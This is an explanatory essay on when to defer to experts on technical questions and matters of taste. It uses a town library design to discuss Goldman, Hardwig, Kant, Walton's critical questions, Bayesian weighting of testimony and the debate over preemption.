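# When to defer to experts on technical questions and on matters of taste

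## What does it mean to defer to an expert, and what is a matter of taste?

Deferring to an expert means believing or choosing something because a person with special knowledge judges it right, without checking that judgement oneself. Philosophers study deference in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and in aesthetics, the theory of beauty and art. Most people accept an engineer's word that a bridge is safe, but many of them resist a critic's word that a painting is good. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference is justified. Psychologists have studied how consistently trained judges assess wine, music and buildings, and how far the public agrees with them.

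Suppose a town has to choose a design for a new library. The drawings hang on the wall at a public meeting, and speakers make five claims about the building:

- The roof will carry the snow.
- Afternoon glare will make the desks hard to use.
- Most residents will like the front.
- It is good architecture.
- The town should build it.

Someone at the meeting then says to trust the experts. For the roof, this advice is fairly clear, because a structural engineer can calculate the load and a hard winter would expose a mistake. Whether the roof can bear the load is a technical question, meaning one whose correct answer does not depend on what the person asking likes.

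The glare is less simple because "hard to use" describes what happens to readers. A lighting consultant can work out where the sun will fall at four o'clock in October, but people who spend their afternoons at library desks may know things about using them that the consultant doesn't. Aristotle made a similar point in the *Politics* when he wrote that the master of a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

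Whether most residents will like the front is a technical question in the sense just given, even though it is about taste. A resident who hates the front can still correctly predict that the neighbours will love it. The useful expert here might be someone who runs surveys. People would probably turn to an architect or a critic to judge the claim "it is good architecture", though they would find it harder to say what could show that verdict to be wrong. Whether the town should build the library depends on the price, what else the money could buy, and what the residents care about, and an architect's training covers little of that.

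### Testimony and deference

Testimony is someone's statement that something is so, taken as a reason to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), some philosophers count any telling as testimony, while others require the speaker to have some competence in the matter. Debates in aesthetics mostly concern "pure" testimony, in which the speaker makes a claim without giving reasons for it. An engineer who tells residents only that the roof will hold has given pure testimony. If the engineer also shows the load calculations, residents who can follow the calculations no longer have to rely on the engineer's word alone.

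Deference differs from other ways of using testimony in that the listener does not check the claim itself. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a listener can check the speaker's honesty and track record (how often the speaker's past judgements proved right by a check that others can make) and still be deferring. So a councillor who phones three other towns to ask whether the engineer's roofs are still standing is deferring to the engineer about this roof. A resident who hears a critic praise the front and studies the model before forming an opinion is not deferring, because the resident used the praise as a reason to look.

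Deference can also lead to either a belief or an action. In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Matt Bennett (2022) separates "epistemic trust", which is believing something because the trusted person says it is the case, from "recommendation trust", which is believing that one should do something because the trusted person says one should. He argues that recommendation trust requires more justification, because a novice who acts on a recommendation has to establish that the action supports what is important to them. A resident could believe everything the architect says about the library and still have no reason to vote for it, if the architect cares about winning prizes and the resident cares about having a warm place to take children.

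### What makes someone an expert

A lay person is someone without special training in a given field. Everybody is a lay person in nearly every field. An engineer, for example, is a lay person in the history of façades. An expert is someone with far more knowledge or skill in a field than most people.

Alvin Goldman (2001) tried to make that loose description more precise in *Experts*. He sets aside people who are expert mainly in doing something well, such as violinists and billiards players, and concentrates on "cognitive" experts, whose expertise lies in knowing things and finding them out. He admits that the line is rough. Architects are hard to classify because designing a good building is a skill, while judging somebody else's design looks more like knowledge, and a person might have one without much of the other.

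Goldman sets three conditions for being an expert. First, an expert has more true beliefs about the field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Second, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs, though Goldman concedes that nobody can say exactly how substantial. This condition is needed because, if nearly everyone is badly mistaken about a subject, someone who avoids two or three of the common errors is ahead of most people but still not an expert. Third, an expert can use this information to answer new questions correctly. Someone who had memorised the snow load on every existing roof in the county, but had no idea how to work out the load on an unfamiliar curved one, would fail the third condition.

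He also allows a weaker sense of "expert," for someone who knows the evidence in a field and what its leading researchers think of it, but is largely wrong on the main questions. Such a person could lecture very well on the field but still give bad advice.

Expertise is distinct from reputation. In Goldman's terms, a reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not the belief is true. Thomas Grundmann points out in *Experts* that unrecognised geniuses have expertise without the reputation, while charlatans have only the reputation. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2025) argue, however, that a person has expert *authority* only if the public appraises that person as an expert, partly because the public has a stake in whether experts look after its interests. Jamie Watson rejects this in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025) and maintains that the public is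 not equipped to adjudicate between experts who disagree. Both sides could agree that a brilliant engineer who moved to town last week is already good at roofs, but they would disagree about whether the engineer has authority over anybody yet.

Grundmann objects to defining expertise by true beliefs at all. He imagines Max, who can do no advanced mathematics but has a friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers any question Max asks him. Max can therefore correctly answer a huge range of mathematical questions, but he is obviously not a mathematician. Goldman's definition partly avoids this objection because it requires experts to know how to apply information. But Goldman also lets experts consult outside data banks, and it isn't obvious why a data bank should be allowed and Andrew should not. Under Grundmann's own definition, an expert has more evidence about the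 field than most people, reasons better from that evidence, and is competent enough *as a result*. Max doesn't qualify because his answers don't come from his own mathematical reasoning. This definition seems to be an improvement, and it matters for taste as well, since a person who repeats the verdicts of famous critics is in Max's position.

For both philosophers, an expert is somebody who tends to get things right. In this sense, somebody can be an expert on whether the library is good architecture only if that question has a right answer. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether questions of taste have right answers. If such experts do exist, outsiders also face the problem of recognising them, as they do with experts on roofs.

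### Why deference is unavoidable

In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) argues that people would be less rational if they believed only what they had personally checked. He gives examples of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his stalling car needs its carburettor rebuilt. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and a good deal of it is accessible only to people with long training or particular talents. Hardwig says he struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, and he suspects that he could never follow the case for relativity however long he worked at it.

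Hardwig proposes that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having evidence for it. Suppose an engineer has evidence that a roof will carry the snow. A resident has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that the engineer does, because the resident knows that the engineer has the right training and has done the calculation. In Hardwig's view, this makes the resident's belief that the roof will hold rational, even if the resident could not do the calculation, understand it, or tell a good one from a bad one.

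Hardwig concedes that this is an odd kind of reason, because he thinks it is not evidence for *p*. The case for the roof is no stronger after B learns about A's work. And if B relies on C, who relies on A, the chain has to end with someone who has done the calculations. Some philosophers would still call B's reasons evidence. Hardwig answers that most of his conclusions hold either way, so long as B's reasons depend on A's.

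The main argument for the proposal is that rejecting it has implausible consequences. In a complex society, people collectively know far more that bears on any one person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If B's belief about the roof were irrational, a very large share of everyone's beliefs would be irrational too, and the problem would get worse as the society learned more. Hardwig finds this absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

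B could ask other engineers whether A is any good. Hardwig thinks this is sensible, but it doesn't restore B's independence, since B now depends on those engineers.

Researchers are no better placed, even in their own subjects. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 events involving "charmed" particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took roughly another 50. One group of 40 physicists and technicians then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the results. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to physical theory that the results might require. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert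 Problem*, makes the general point that people lack the time, and often the capacity, to become expert in more than a very few domains.

Hardwig goes further and concludes that rational lay people should usually not make up their own minds on subjects where there are experts. They may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. If the experts are divided and lay people cannot rank them, they should suspend belief or admit to choosing on a nonrational basis. Goldman thinks Hardwig underrates lay people, who can sometimes find good reasons to trust one expert over another, and he objects to Hardwig's later description of their trust as "blind".

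The shortage of time and talent means that everyone must defer about most things, but it doesn't determine which things, and Hardwig himself says that people can choose where to be independent. This shortage also matters much more for some of the claims about the library than for others, since checking the roof takes an engineering education, whereas anyone can look at a drawing of the front. Hardwig also limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and he thinks an expert's opinion is more likely to be right where sustained inquiry is an effective way to settle the question. Plenty of people would deny that "it is good architecture" is a claim of that sort and would call it a matter of taste.

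### Four meanings of "a matter of taste"

A matter of taste is a question whose answer depends, at least partly, on how much people enjoy or dislike something. People often use the phrase to end an argument. Whether it should end one depends on which of four questions they have in mind: what I will enjoy, what most people will enjoy, what is good by a shared standard, or what we should choose together. Immanuel Kant's *On the Aesthetic Taste*, a selection from his *Critique of Judgement*, gives examples that help separate these questions.

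The first case is a resident who wonders, "Will I like reading in there?" Kant's similar example is a man who says that Canary wine is pleasant and is content when somebody tells him he should say it is pleasant *to him*. One person finds violet soft and lovely, and another finds it faded and dead. Kant thinks it would be folly to tell either of them they are mistaken. The resident may still expect to love the reading room but find it oppressive within a week, so advice can help, though the resident's own experience settles the question.

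The claim that most residents will like the library's front needs more than one person's experience to support it. Kant describes a host who entertains so well that all his guests are pleased, and people say that "he has taste". The host has learned from experience what people generally enjoy. His rules usually hold, but not always, so one guest's boredom does not refute them. A forecast about the library's front is the same kind of generalization, and the town could test it by asking people.

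In Kant's view, calling the library beautiful, or good architecture, is a larger claim than saying one likes it. He thinks it would be laughable to say of a house or a poem that it is "beautiful for me", because the speaker claims to judge for everyone and talks as though beauty were a property of the thing. The speaker *demands* that others agree, rather than predicting it from past agreement, and thinks that those who disagree lack taste. If Kant has described the practice correctly, a survey showing that 80% of residents like the front, or that 80% dislike it, would not settle whether it is beautiful. Whether anyone is entitled to demand agreement is a separate question. "Good architecture" may also cover more than beauty, such as how well the plan works, which would be easier to check.

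The last question is what the town should choose. Kant imagines someone asking him whether a palace is beautiful. He could reply that he dislikes things made only to be stared at, that the powerful waste the people's labor on such luxuries, as Rousseau might complain, or that alone on an island he wouldn't even wish for a palace if he had a comfortable hut. Kant is willing to grant all of this, but considers it irrelevant to whether the palace is beautiful. A town council does have to consider such objections, because cost and use are a large part of its decision. And while a resident who dislikes Canary wine can order something else, the town will get only one library, so the council has to choose for people who disagree.

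Iskra Fileva's *What Do Experts Know* explains why expert knowledge is not enough here, using the example of an epidemiologist who recommends a lockdown. The epidemiologist knows how disease spreads, but a lockdown causes other harms, including depression, so anyone who simply takes the epidemiologist's word is relying on "partial expertise". Somebody also has to weigh the harms and benefits, and Fileva sees no reason to think epidemiologists are experts in that. The engineer and the architect are in much the same position when they tell the town to build.

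In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated 1924), Socrates says that the Athenian Assembly sent for builders when it had to deal with a building. If an amateur tried to advise, however rich or well-born, the Assembly laughed at him and shouted him down. On affairs of state, it would listen to a smith, a shoemaker or a sea-captain, and nobody objected that the speaker had no training. Socrates supposes that the Athenians thought building could be taught and governing could not. Under those rules, a shoemaker could not advise the Assembly on the library's roof, but he could speak on whether Athens should pay for it.

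## When is an appeal to authority a good argument?

An appeal to authority is an argument that a claim is true, or probably true, because an expert says so. For example, someone at the library meeting might argue that the roof will carry the snow because the structural engineer says it will. Logic textbooks used to list such arguments as fallacies. Most theorists now accept many of them as evidence, though later information can overturn it.

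### How the appeal to authority became a fallacy

John Locke gave the appeal to authority its Latin name, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, which means roughly "argument from modesty". He was describing a debating tactic in which a speaker cites people known for their learning or eminence, and the opponent backs down because contradicting them would look proud or insolent. Locke objected that the opponent's silence is not evidence that the claim is true, since a modest person may fail to object to something false. In his view, people gain knowledge only from proofs and from evidence about the things themselves.

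Suppose a resident asks where the meltwater will go, and the chair replies that the engineer has thirty years' experience and that it is hardly the resident's place to ask. If the resident drops the question out of embarrassment, nobody has learned anything about the roof. Locke is right about this exchange, but his criticism doesn't apply to a resident who believes the engineer because engineers are usually right about roofs. That reasoning doesn't depend on embarrassment.

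According to Walton's *On a Razor's Edge* (2014), theorists in a more positivistic period regarded expert opinion as subjective and thought it should always give way to knowledge of the facts. Researchers who study argument later examined many appeals to expert opinion and found that a good number were reasonable. Walton still takes Locke's worry seriously. He thinks people tend to give experts too much credit, and that a clever speaker can exploit this by making anyone who questions an expert look presumptuous.

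Walton calls the argument defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion but new information can defeat it. He borrows the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways this can happen. A "rebutter" is a reason to think the conclusion false, such as a load test in which a model of the roof buckles. An "undercutter" only weakens the link between the reason and the conclusion. Pollock's example is an object that looks red to someone who then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so. If the town learns that the engineer never opened the drawings, that is also an undercutter, because it weakens the town's reason to believe the engineer without showing that the roof is unsound.

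Another school, pragma-dialectics, looks for the fault in how people use the appeal during a discussion. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) explains that this school defines a fallacy as a move that breaks the rules for settling a disagreement rationally. If the council has agreed to defend its design and then answers every question with "the engineer approved it", it is dodging its obligation to give reasons, even if the engineer is excellent. This seems a fair description of a common abuse, but it is less helpful to residents who cannot follow the calculations and want to know whether the engineer's approval is a good reason to trust the roof.

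### Walton's scheme and its six questions

Walton addressed that problem in 1997 with an "argumentation scheme", a template for a common type of argument. Its premises are that E is an expert in domain D, that E asserts A, and that A falls within D. The conclusion is that A is plausible. He attached six critical questions, which a listener can put to any argument of this form. In the case of the library roof, they might go as follows:

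1. How credible is E as an expert? A structural engineer who has designed large roofs for years gives the town more reason for belief than a recent graduate does.
2. Is E an expert in the field that A is in? The engineer may have worked mainly on foundations. There is also a subtler problem if the engineer says the roof is "safe enough". That phrase includes a view about how much risk is acceptable, so Fileva's point about the epidemiologist applies to it.
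3. What did E assert that implies A? Perhaps the engineer wrote only that the roof meets the building code, and the architect turned this into a promise that it will carry any snow the town gets.
4. Is E personally reliable as a source? The town would want to know if the engineer has lied about earlier projects, or owns shares in the company supplying the steel.
5. Is A consistent with what other experts assert? The county's own engineer might have looked at the same drawings and refused to sign.
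6. Is E's assertion based on evidence? The engineer may have calculated the load on this roof, or may have glanced at the drawing and remembered a similar one.

These are sensible questions, but *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* points out that answering them takes a huge amount of knowledge about fields, credentials, other experts' claims and what counts as evidence. A lay person may have to ask another expert for some of the answers. Walton still advises asking them. He thinks patients, for instance, should question their doctors about any part of a recommended treatment they have doubts about.

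The list also doesn't indicate how much each answer should matter. If the engineer is highly competent and has done the calculation, but has a small financial stake in the project, the town would need a way to combine these facts to decide how confident to be.

### How much one expert's word should change a belief

Bayesian accounts of argument offer a way to do this. They treat belief as a matter of degree, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), and use Bayes' theorem to work out how much new evidence should change it. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that this approach captures important aspects of a source's reliability that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments do not address.

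The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds describe the listener's belief before hearing the expert, and the posterior odds describe what it should be afterwards. When an expert says yes, the likelihood ratio is the chance of a yes if the claim is true, divided by the chance of a yes if the claim is false.

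Suppose a resident thinks the flat roof looks flimsy and gives it only a 0.30 chance of carrying the snow. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that the engineer approves 90% of roofs that would hold and 20% of roofs that would not. The likelihood ratio for an approval is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. If the engineer approves this roof, multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of about 1.93, or a probability of about 0.66. The approval more than doubles the resident's confidence, but the resident should still think the roof has about a one in three chance of failing.

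The 90% figure means little by itself. If an engineer approved 90% of good roofs and 90% of bad ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the resident should stay at 0.30. Walton's questions matter because a lack of skill or a conflict of interest lowers the ratio. An engineer who lacks skill will approve more bad roofs by mistake, and one who owns shares in the steel company may approve them on purpose.

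In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) built Walton's considerations into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which a source's expertise and trustworthiness both affect how much an assertion should count. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, which simulates elections with a model of this kind, defines expertise as how likely the source is to be able to give accurate information, and trustworthiness as how likely the source is to intend to give it.

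Harris and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way. In two experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was when an expert supported it, and their ratings were broadly consistent with the model's predictions. People could reach similar answers without multiplying odds in their heads, using only a rough sense that skill and honesty both matter.

In a later experiment, reported in *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed*, Hornikx, Harris and Boekema (2017) gave 146 Dutch participants short dialogues about municipal plans. In one, a professor of retail marketing who is right 80% of the time says that a car-free street will bring in more customers. Road workers, each right 52.5% of the time on such matters, say it won't. Participants had to state how many road workers it would take to outweigh the professor. By the formula, the answer is about 14 if the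 workers reach their opinions independently. If each were right 60% of the time, four would be enough.

Participants asked for more lay people when the expert was more accurate and for fewer when the lay people were more accurate, as the formula requires. Across the 25 combinations of accuracy, the Bayesian predictions explained 54% of the variance in the average answers. People did worst when the expert was right 99.99% of the time. Such an expert should outweigh about 230 lay people who are right 51% of the time, but the average answers stayed below 60. So people seem to understand fairly well how the factors work, but less well how much weight an almost infallible expert should get. The experimenters told everyone how accurate each source was, which residents at a town meeting would rarely know.

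### When agreement among experts counts

Now suppose a second engineer, exactly as accurate as the first, also approves the library roof. How confident the resident should become depends on how the second engineer formed that opinion.

| What the second engineer did | Resident's belief that the roof will hold |
|---|---|
| Worked independently and approved it | 0.90 |
| Reviewed the first engineer's work, would have caught half of any mistaken approvals, and approved it | 0.79 |
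| Copied the first engineer's answer | 0.66 |
| Worked independently and rejected it | 0.19 |

In the top row, the resident multiplies the odds that the roof is sound by 4.5 again. In the third row, the resident learns nothing new, because the second engineer would have said yes whether the roof was sound or not. A rejection lowers the resident's belief below its starting point of 0.30. These engineers reject only 10% of good roofs but 80% of bad ones, so a no is stronger evidence than a yes.

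Goldman uses the same reasoning against the idea that a novice should simply side with the larger group of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no support to the guru's opinion, even though each is as reliable as the guru. Likewise, if four people repeat a rumour that they all accepted uncritically from the same source, the fourth telling should not make it more believable than the first.

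His formal argument concerns two people, X and Y, who both believe a claim H. After taking X's belief into account, the novice should multiply the odds by a further ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{Y believes H, given that X does and H is true})}{P(\text{Y believes H, given that X does and H is false})}$$

If Y follows X blindly, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 both when X is right and when X is wrong, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

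This can happen in two ways. Y may reach the belief by a separate route, such as another experiment. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, look for objections X never considered, and find that none succeeds. So Goldman does not require experts to work in isolation. A second engineer who checks the first one's calculations for mistakes provides real evidence.

Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts were independent unless there was reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field very often take ideas from the same person. He accepts that the number of experts on each side may be enough to decide the question when nearly all of them agree. When experts are more evenly divided, a smaller group's view can deserve more weight if its members are more reliable or more independent. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not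 tell a novice to believe the creationists.

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, shows that experts can fail to be independent even if they have never met. He imagines Dawn, who judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people who judge it by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An outsider should think both answers equally likely, even if the others all discovered their method separately, because everyone who used it was bound to get the same result. Two engineers in different countries would be in this position if they relied on the same faulty software, and critics who share a teacher might be too.

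In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady rejects Goldman's general principle that a second opinion adds nothing when it depends entirely on the first. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He does see some truth behind the principle, and uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it. In a cascade, people who decide one after another copy those ahead of them and ignore their own information, so many people may agree on the basis of very little evidence. Still, Coady gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority when experts disagree.

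Barnett discusses an argument by Jennifer Lackey that gives some support to Coady's side. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, but only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. His copying then gives an outsider who was unsure about Beth evidence that she is reliable. Similarly, a guru's followers might be people who would have left if the guru kept making mistakes. Barnett replies that the relevant evidence is Chad's favourable assessment of Beth. If the outsider already knew about it, Chad's copied answer would add nothing.

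Goldman's arithmetic is correct for people who follow blindly. Real followers usually exercise some judgement in choosing whom to follow, so their agreement may be some evidence, though probably much less than their number would suggest. Experts who approach a problem differently are also valuable. *Value of independence between experts* argues that a group with a wider range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a false hypothesis. For the roof, the town would do better to pay one engineer to look for mistakes than to collect ten signatures from the same office.

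### Mizrahi's case against expert opinion

An appeal to authority assumes that experts are noticeably more likely to endorse a claim when it is true. Moti Mizrahi denies this in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak* (2016), defending an argument he first published in 2013. He says an argument from expert opinion is weak unless the expert's judgement makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that studies of experts suggest it does not. He is concerned with cases in which the listener has no other reason to believe the claim. If there is other evidence, he thinks people should appeal to it directly.

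In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi relies on experiments about decisions, forecasts and diagnoses, in which experts often did no better than novices and sometimes no better than guessing. He asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time. He also collects evidence that experts have the same biases as other people. Physicians' decisions change when researchers describe the same treatment in terms of losses instead of gains. The order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affects their verdicts. Expert police drivers overrate themselves about as much as novices do.

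Markus Seidel accepts that experts' opinions count as evidence only if experts are reliable, but he denies that they are generally unreliable. He warns that reasonable doubt about authorities is no reason to abandon epistemic trust. Hinton calls Mizrahi "confused", and Mizrahi replies that Hinton addressed objections to the argument rather than the argument itself. Walton objects that Mizrahi reduces the scheme to "Expert E says that A, therefore A" and leaves out the other premises. Mizrahi responds that every version of the scheme, however many questions come with it, relies on the assumption that an expert's judgement is evidence.

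David Botting disputes the first premise because he thinks an expert's opinion can be a strong reason for a *tentative* belief. In a 2019 reply, *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, Mizrahi says Botting confuses how firmly someone holds a belief with how well the evidence supports it. Botting also points out that an expert who does no better than a novice might still do better than chance. Mizrahi answers that novices only guess, and that a guesser has a 50% chance of being right.

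Botting has the stronger argument in that last exchange. Novices often know something, and a guess has an even chance only when there are two equally likely answers. A clock face can show 720 different minutes, so a watch like Mizrahi's that showed the right one 55% of the time would be far better than guessing, even if it was a poor watch. On a yes-or-no question, the answer of an expert who is right 55% of the time, whichever answer is correct, has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. It would raise the resident's confidence in the roof from 0.30 to 0.34. That is weak evidence, as Mizrahi says, but ten independent experts of this kind who all agreed would provide a good deal of evidence.

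The findings about bias don't show that experts' opinions are worthless, since police drivers can be just as vain as novices and still drive much better. To show that they are worthless, Mizrahi needs evidence about how often experts are right, and his evidence of that kind comes largely from forecasting, diagnosis and similar tasks. He concludes from it that, for *any* given appeal to an expert, there is good reason to doubt that the expert's word makes the claim plausible. This conclusion is too broad. Experts are much more accurate in some fields than in others, so poor forecasts by political pundits are no reason to expect a structural engineer to be wrong about a beam.

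Mizrahi's own position also allows for deference in principle. He grants that an argument would be strong if most of what the expert had said on the subject was correct, but he takes the studies as evidence that this is probably false of any given expert. He reasonably objects to defending expertise by declaring that people who turn out to be wrong were never experts. Goldman's definition does require experts to be somewhat reliable, but it doesn't help residents find out whether the engineer in front of them meets it. Mizrahi's argument is still useful as a warning that a title and a confident manner do not establish a likelihood ratio of 4.5. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) draws a similar lesson from the research and rewrites Walton's questions to reflect what studies have found about when experts are reliable.

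### What the expert has to be right about

To work out the engineer's likelihood ratio, someone has to separate the roofs that hold from those that fail and count how many of each the engineer approved. Whether a roof holds under snow doesn't depend on the engineer's opinion. The same method works for a consultant who predicts that most residents will like the library's front, because the town can survey them after it opens.

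Suppose an architect says that the library is good architecture. The resident would need to know what percentage of good buildings this architect praises, and what percentage of bad ones, which requires sorting buildings into good and bad without relying on the architect's praise. The two percentages exist if there is a fact about which buildings are good, even if nobody has measured them. Otherwise, the resident has nothing to put into the formula, even if a hundred architects independently agree.

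The resident could replace the claim with one that can be checked, such as "other architects will praise it" or "I will enjoy reading there". An architect might have an excellent record of predicting either. But the resident asked whether the library was good architecture, which is a different question.

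## Should an expert's judgement replace your own or be weighed with it?

In the library roof calculation, the resident's impression that the roof looked flimsy still counted after the engineer approved it, and kept the resident's confidence down to 0.66. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski would say that the resident should have left that impression out of the calculation. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, she argues that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces" a person's other reasons on the question. Philosophers call this view preemption. Its opponents think an expert's word is strong evidence that people should weigh with everything else they know.

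### From obeying to believing

Zagzebski adapted preemption from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who wanted to explain when people ought to obey a government. Raz thinks a legitimate order replaces a person's own reasons for acting. Normally, someone has authority over you if you will do better by following their orders than by working out alone what you have most reason to do.

Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority knows about being late and the cost of a ticket, but leaves both out of the decision to stop. Likewise, a resident who treats the engineer as an authority may notice that the roof looks thin, but shouldn't use this in deciding whether it will hold. Zagzebski thinks you may treat someone as an authority after conscientiously judging that you are more likely to reach the truth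 by believing what they believe than by working it out alone.

### The track-record argument

Raz also gave the main argument for preemption. Suppose a resident and an engineer each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about buildings. The resident is right 70% of the time and the engineer 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on about 630 questions and both wrong on about 30. The engineer will be right on about 270 of the 340 questions where they disagree, or about 79%.

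If the resident gives the engineer's opinion extra weight but still sometimes overrules it, the odds are nearly four to one that the resident is wrong each time. The table shows the results of several policies.

| Resident's policy | Right | Wrong | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the engineer | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Overrule the engineer in half of all disagreements, chosen at random | 800 | 200 | 0 |
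| Always follow the engineer | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Suspend judgement whenever they disagree | 630 | 30 | 340 |

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one flashes otherwise. Rats always bet on green, so they are right 75% of the time. People bet on green only about 75% of the time, so they would be right about 63% of the time. She concludes that people who have identified an expert should always follow the expert's advice.

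Lackey replies that, even if this is good advice, it doesn't require anyone to *replace* their own reasons. A resident could weigh both opinions and still side with the engineer every time, because the engineer's opinion is so much stronger. This seems right, and preemption may also have a further problem. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, a resident who weighs the opinions will be about 95% confident when the two agree and 79% confident when they disagree. A resident who simply adopts the engineer's answer will be 90% confident in both cases. Both residents will give the same 1,000 answers, but only the one who weighs the opinions will know which answers most need a second look.

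### Where the analogy with politics fails

Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, thinks people often should let an expert's judgement replace their own, but he rejects Zagzebski's argument for it. Raz's own example, deciding whether to sell some shares, has only two options because putting off the decision has the same result as not selling, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. In the last row of the table, suspending judgement cuts the resident's mistakes from 100 to 30, far fewer than the engineer makes.

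The resident gives up 270 true beliefs to avoid 70 false ones, though, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is about four times as bad as a true one is good. Keren has shown that following the expert isn't always the best policy, but it will often be a good one.

He also points out that governments, unlike experts, can create reasons. People may have no duty to drive on the left until a law requires it. An engineer who says the roof will hold can only pass on good reasons that already exist. If the engineer has none, their word gives the resident a misleading reason to believe the roof will hold.

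This affects when deference is justified. Keren imagines Al, who knows that he would probably get a question wrong. He also knows that Sue, a second-year student, would probably get it wrong too, though she is slightly more likely to be right than he is. Sue is Al's best source, but he still isn't justified in believing her. He would need grounds for thinking that she has good reasons for her answer.

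Keren's case for preemption starts from trust. Parents who trust a babysitter think they have a reason not to install cameras at home. Similarly, he argues, people who trust a speaker have a reason not to recheck all the evidence as a precaution. Christoph Jäger (2022) answers in *Epistemic Authority* that trust comes in degrees, so people can take fewer precautions without giving them all up.

### Outrageous judgements

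Suppose a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. If the physician's word replaces all the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds to object.

Changing one figure in the earlier example shows why the patient should object. Suppose the mistake is so blatant that a lay person is right about such things 95% of the time, while the expert is still right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the lay person is right about 68% of the time. Lackey therefore recommends following experts except when their claims are highly doubtful, and she argues that this policy would do better than the rats.

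This argument works only if its figures are right. Questions that are easy for lay people are usually even easier for experts. If the expert's accuracy on them is 99%, the expert is right in about 84% of disagreements, and the lay person should defer. The case of the prescription is different because something has plainly gone wrong. The physician may have misspoken, or be drunk or exhausted, so the usual accuracy figure no longer applies.

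The lay person also has to know which questions belong in the 95% group, and a feeling of certainty is a poor guide. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but in studies about 85% of people didn't switch. In another of his examples, adding 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator would let it stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Many people find this absurd, but it follows from dividing 12 by 2π.

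Zagzebski replies that the patient in the pills case can stop treating the physician as an authority. The patient might be 99% sure that the physician is the better judge of treatments, but 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient can't keep both beliefs, so it makes sense to give up the less certain one.

Lackey objects that this is just weighing, since the patient is comparing the physician's claim with other things the patient knows. She also worries about people who never withdraw their trust. If a congregation regards its pastor as a moral authority, and the pastor teaches that women are morally inferior to men, Zagzebski's view seems to imply that the members are rational to believe it. Lackey's first objection is hard to answer, because a patient who is allowed to use evidence about pills to decide whether to listen to the physician hasn't really set that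 evidence aside.

### A narrower kind of preemption

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend preemption differently. They argue that learning what an authority believes undercuts lay people's own evidence, just as learning that a red light is shining on an object undercuts its red look as evidence that it is red. Lay people typically also gain reason to think that the authority has already evaluated their evidence better than they could, so they should stop relying on it directly.

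Grundmann illustrates the argument with Sara, a pupil who learns that, according to Einstein, there isn't always a plain fact about whether two events are simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests that he is wrong. But Einstein had everyday experiences too, and almost certainly took them into account. If Sara lowers her confidence in his view because of her own experience, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from a judgement she considers better than her own.

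He attaches three conditions to this. Sara must have no reason to think that:

- she has evidence that the expert lacks;
- the expert relied on reasons from outside the field;
- the evidence allows more than one rational answer.

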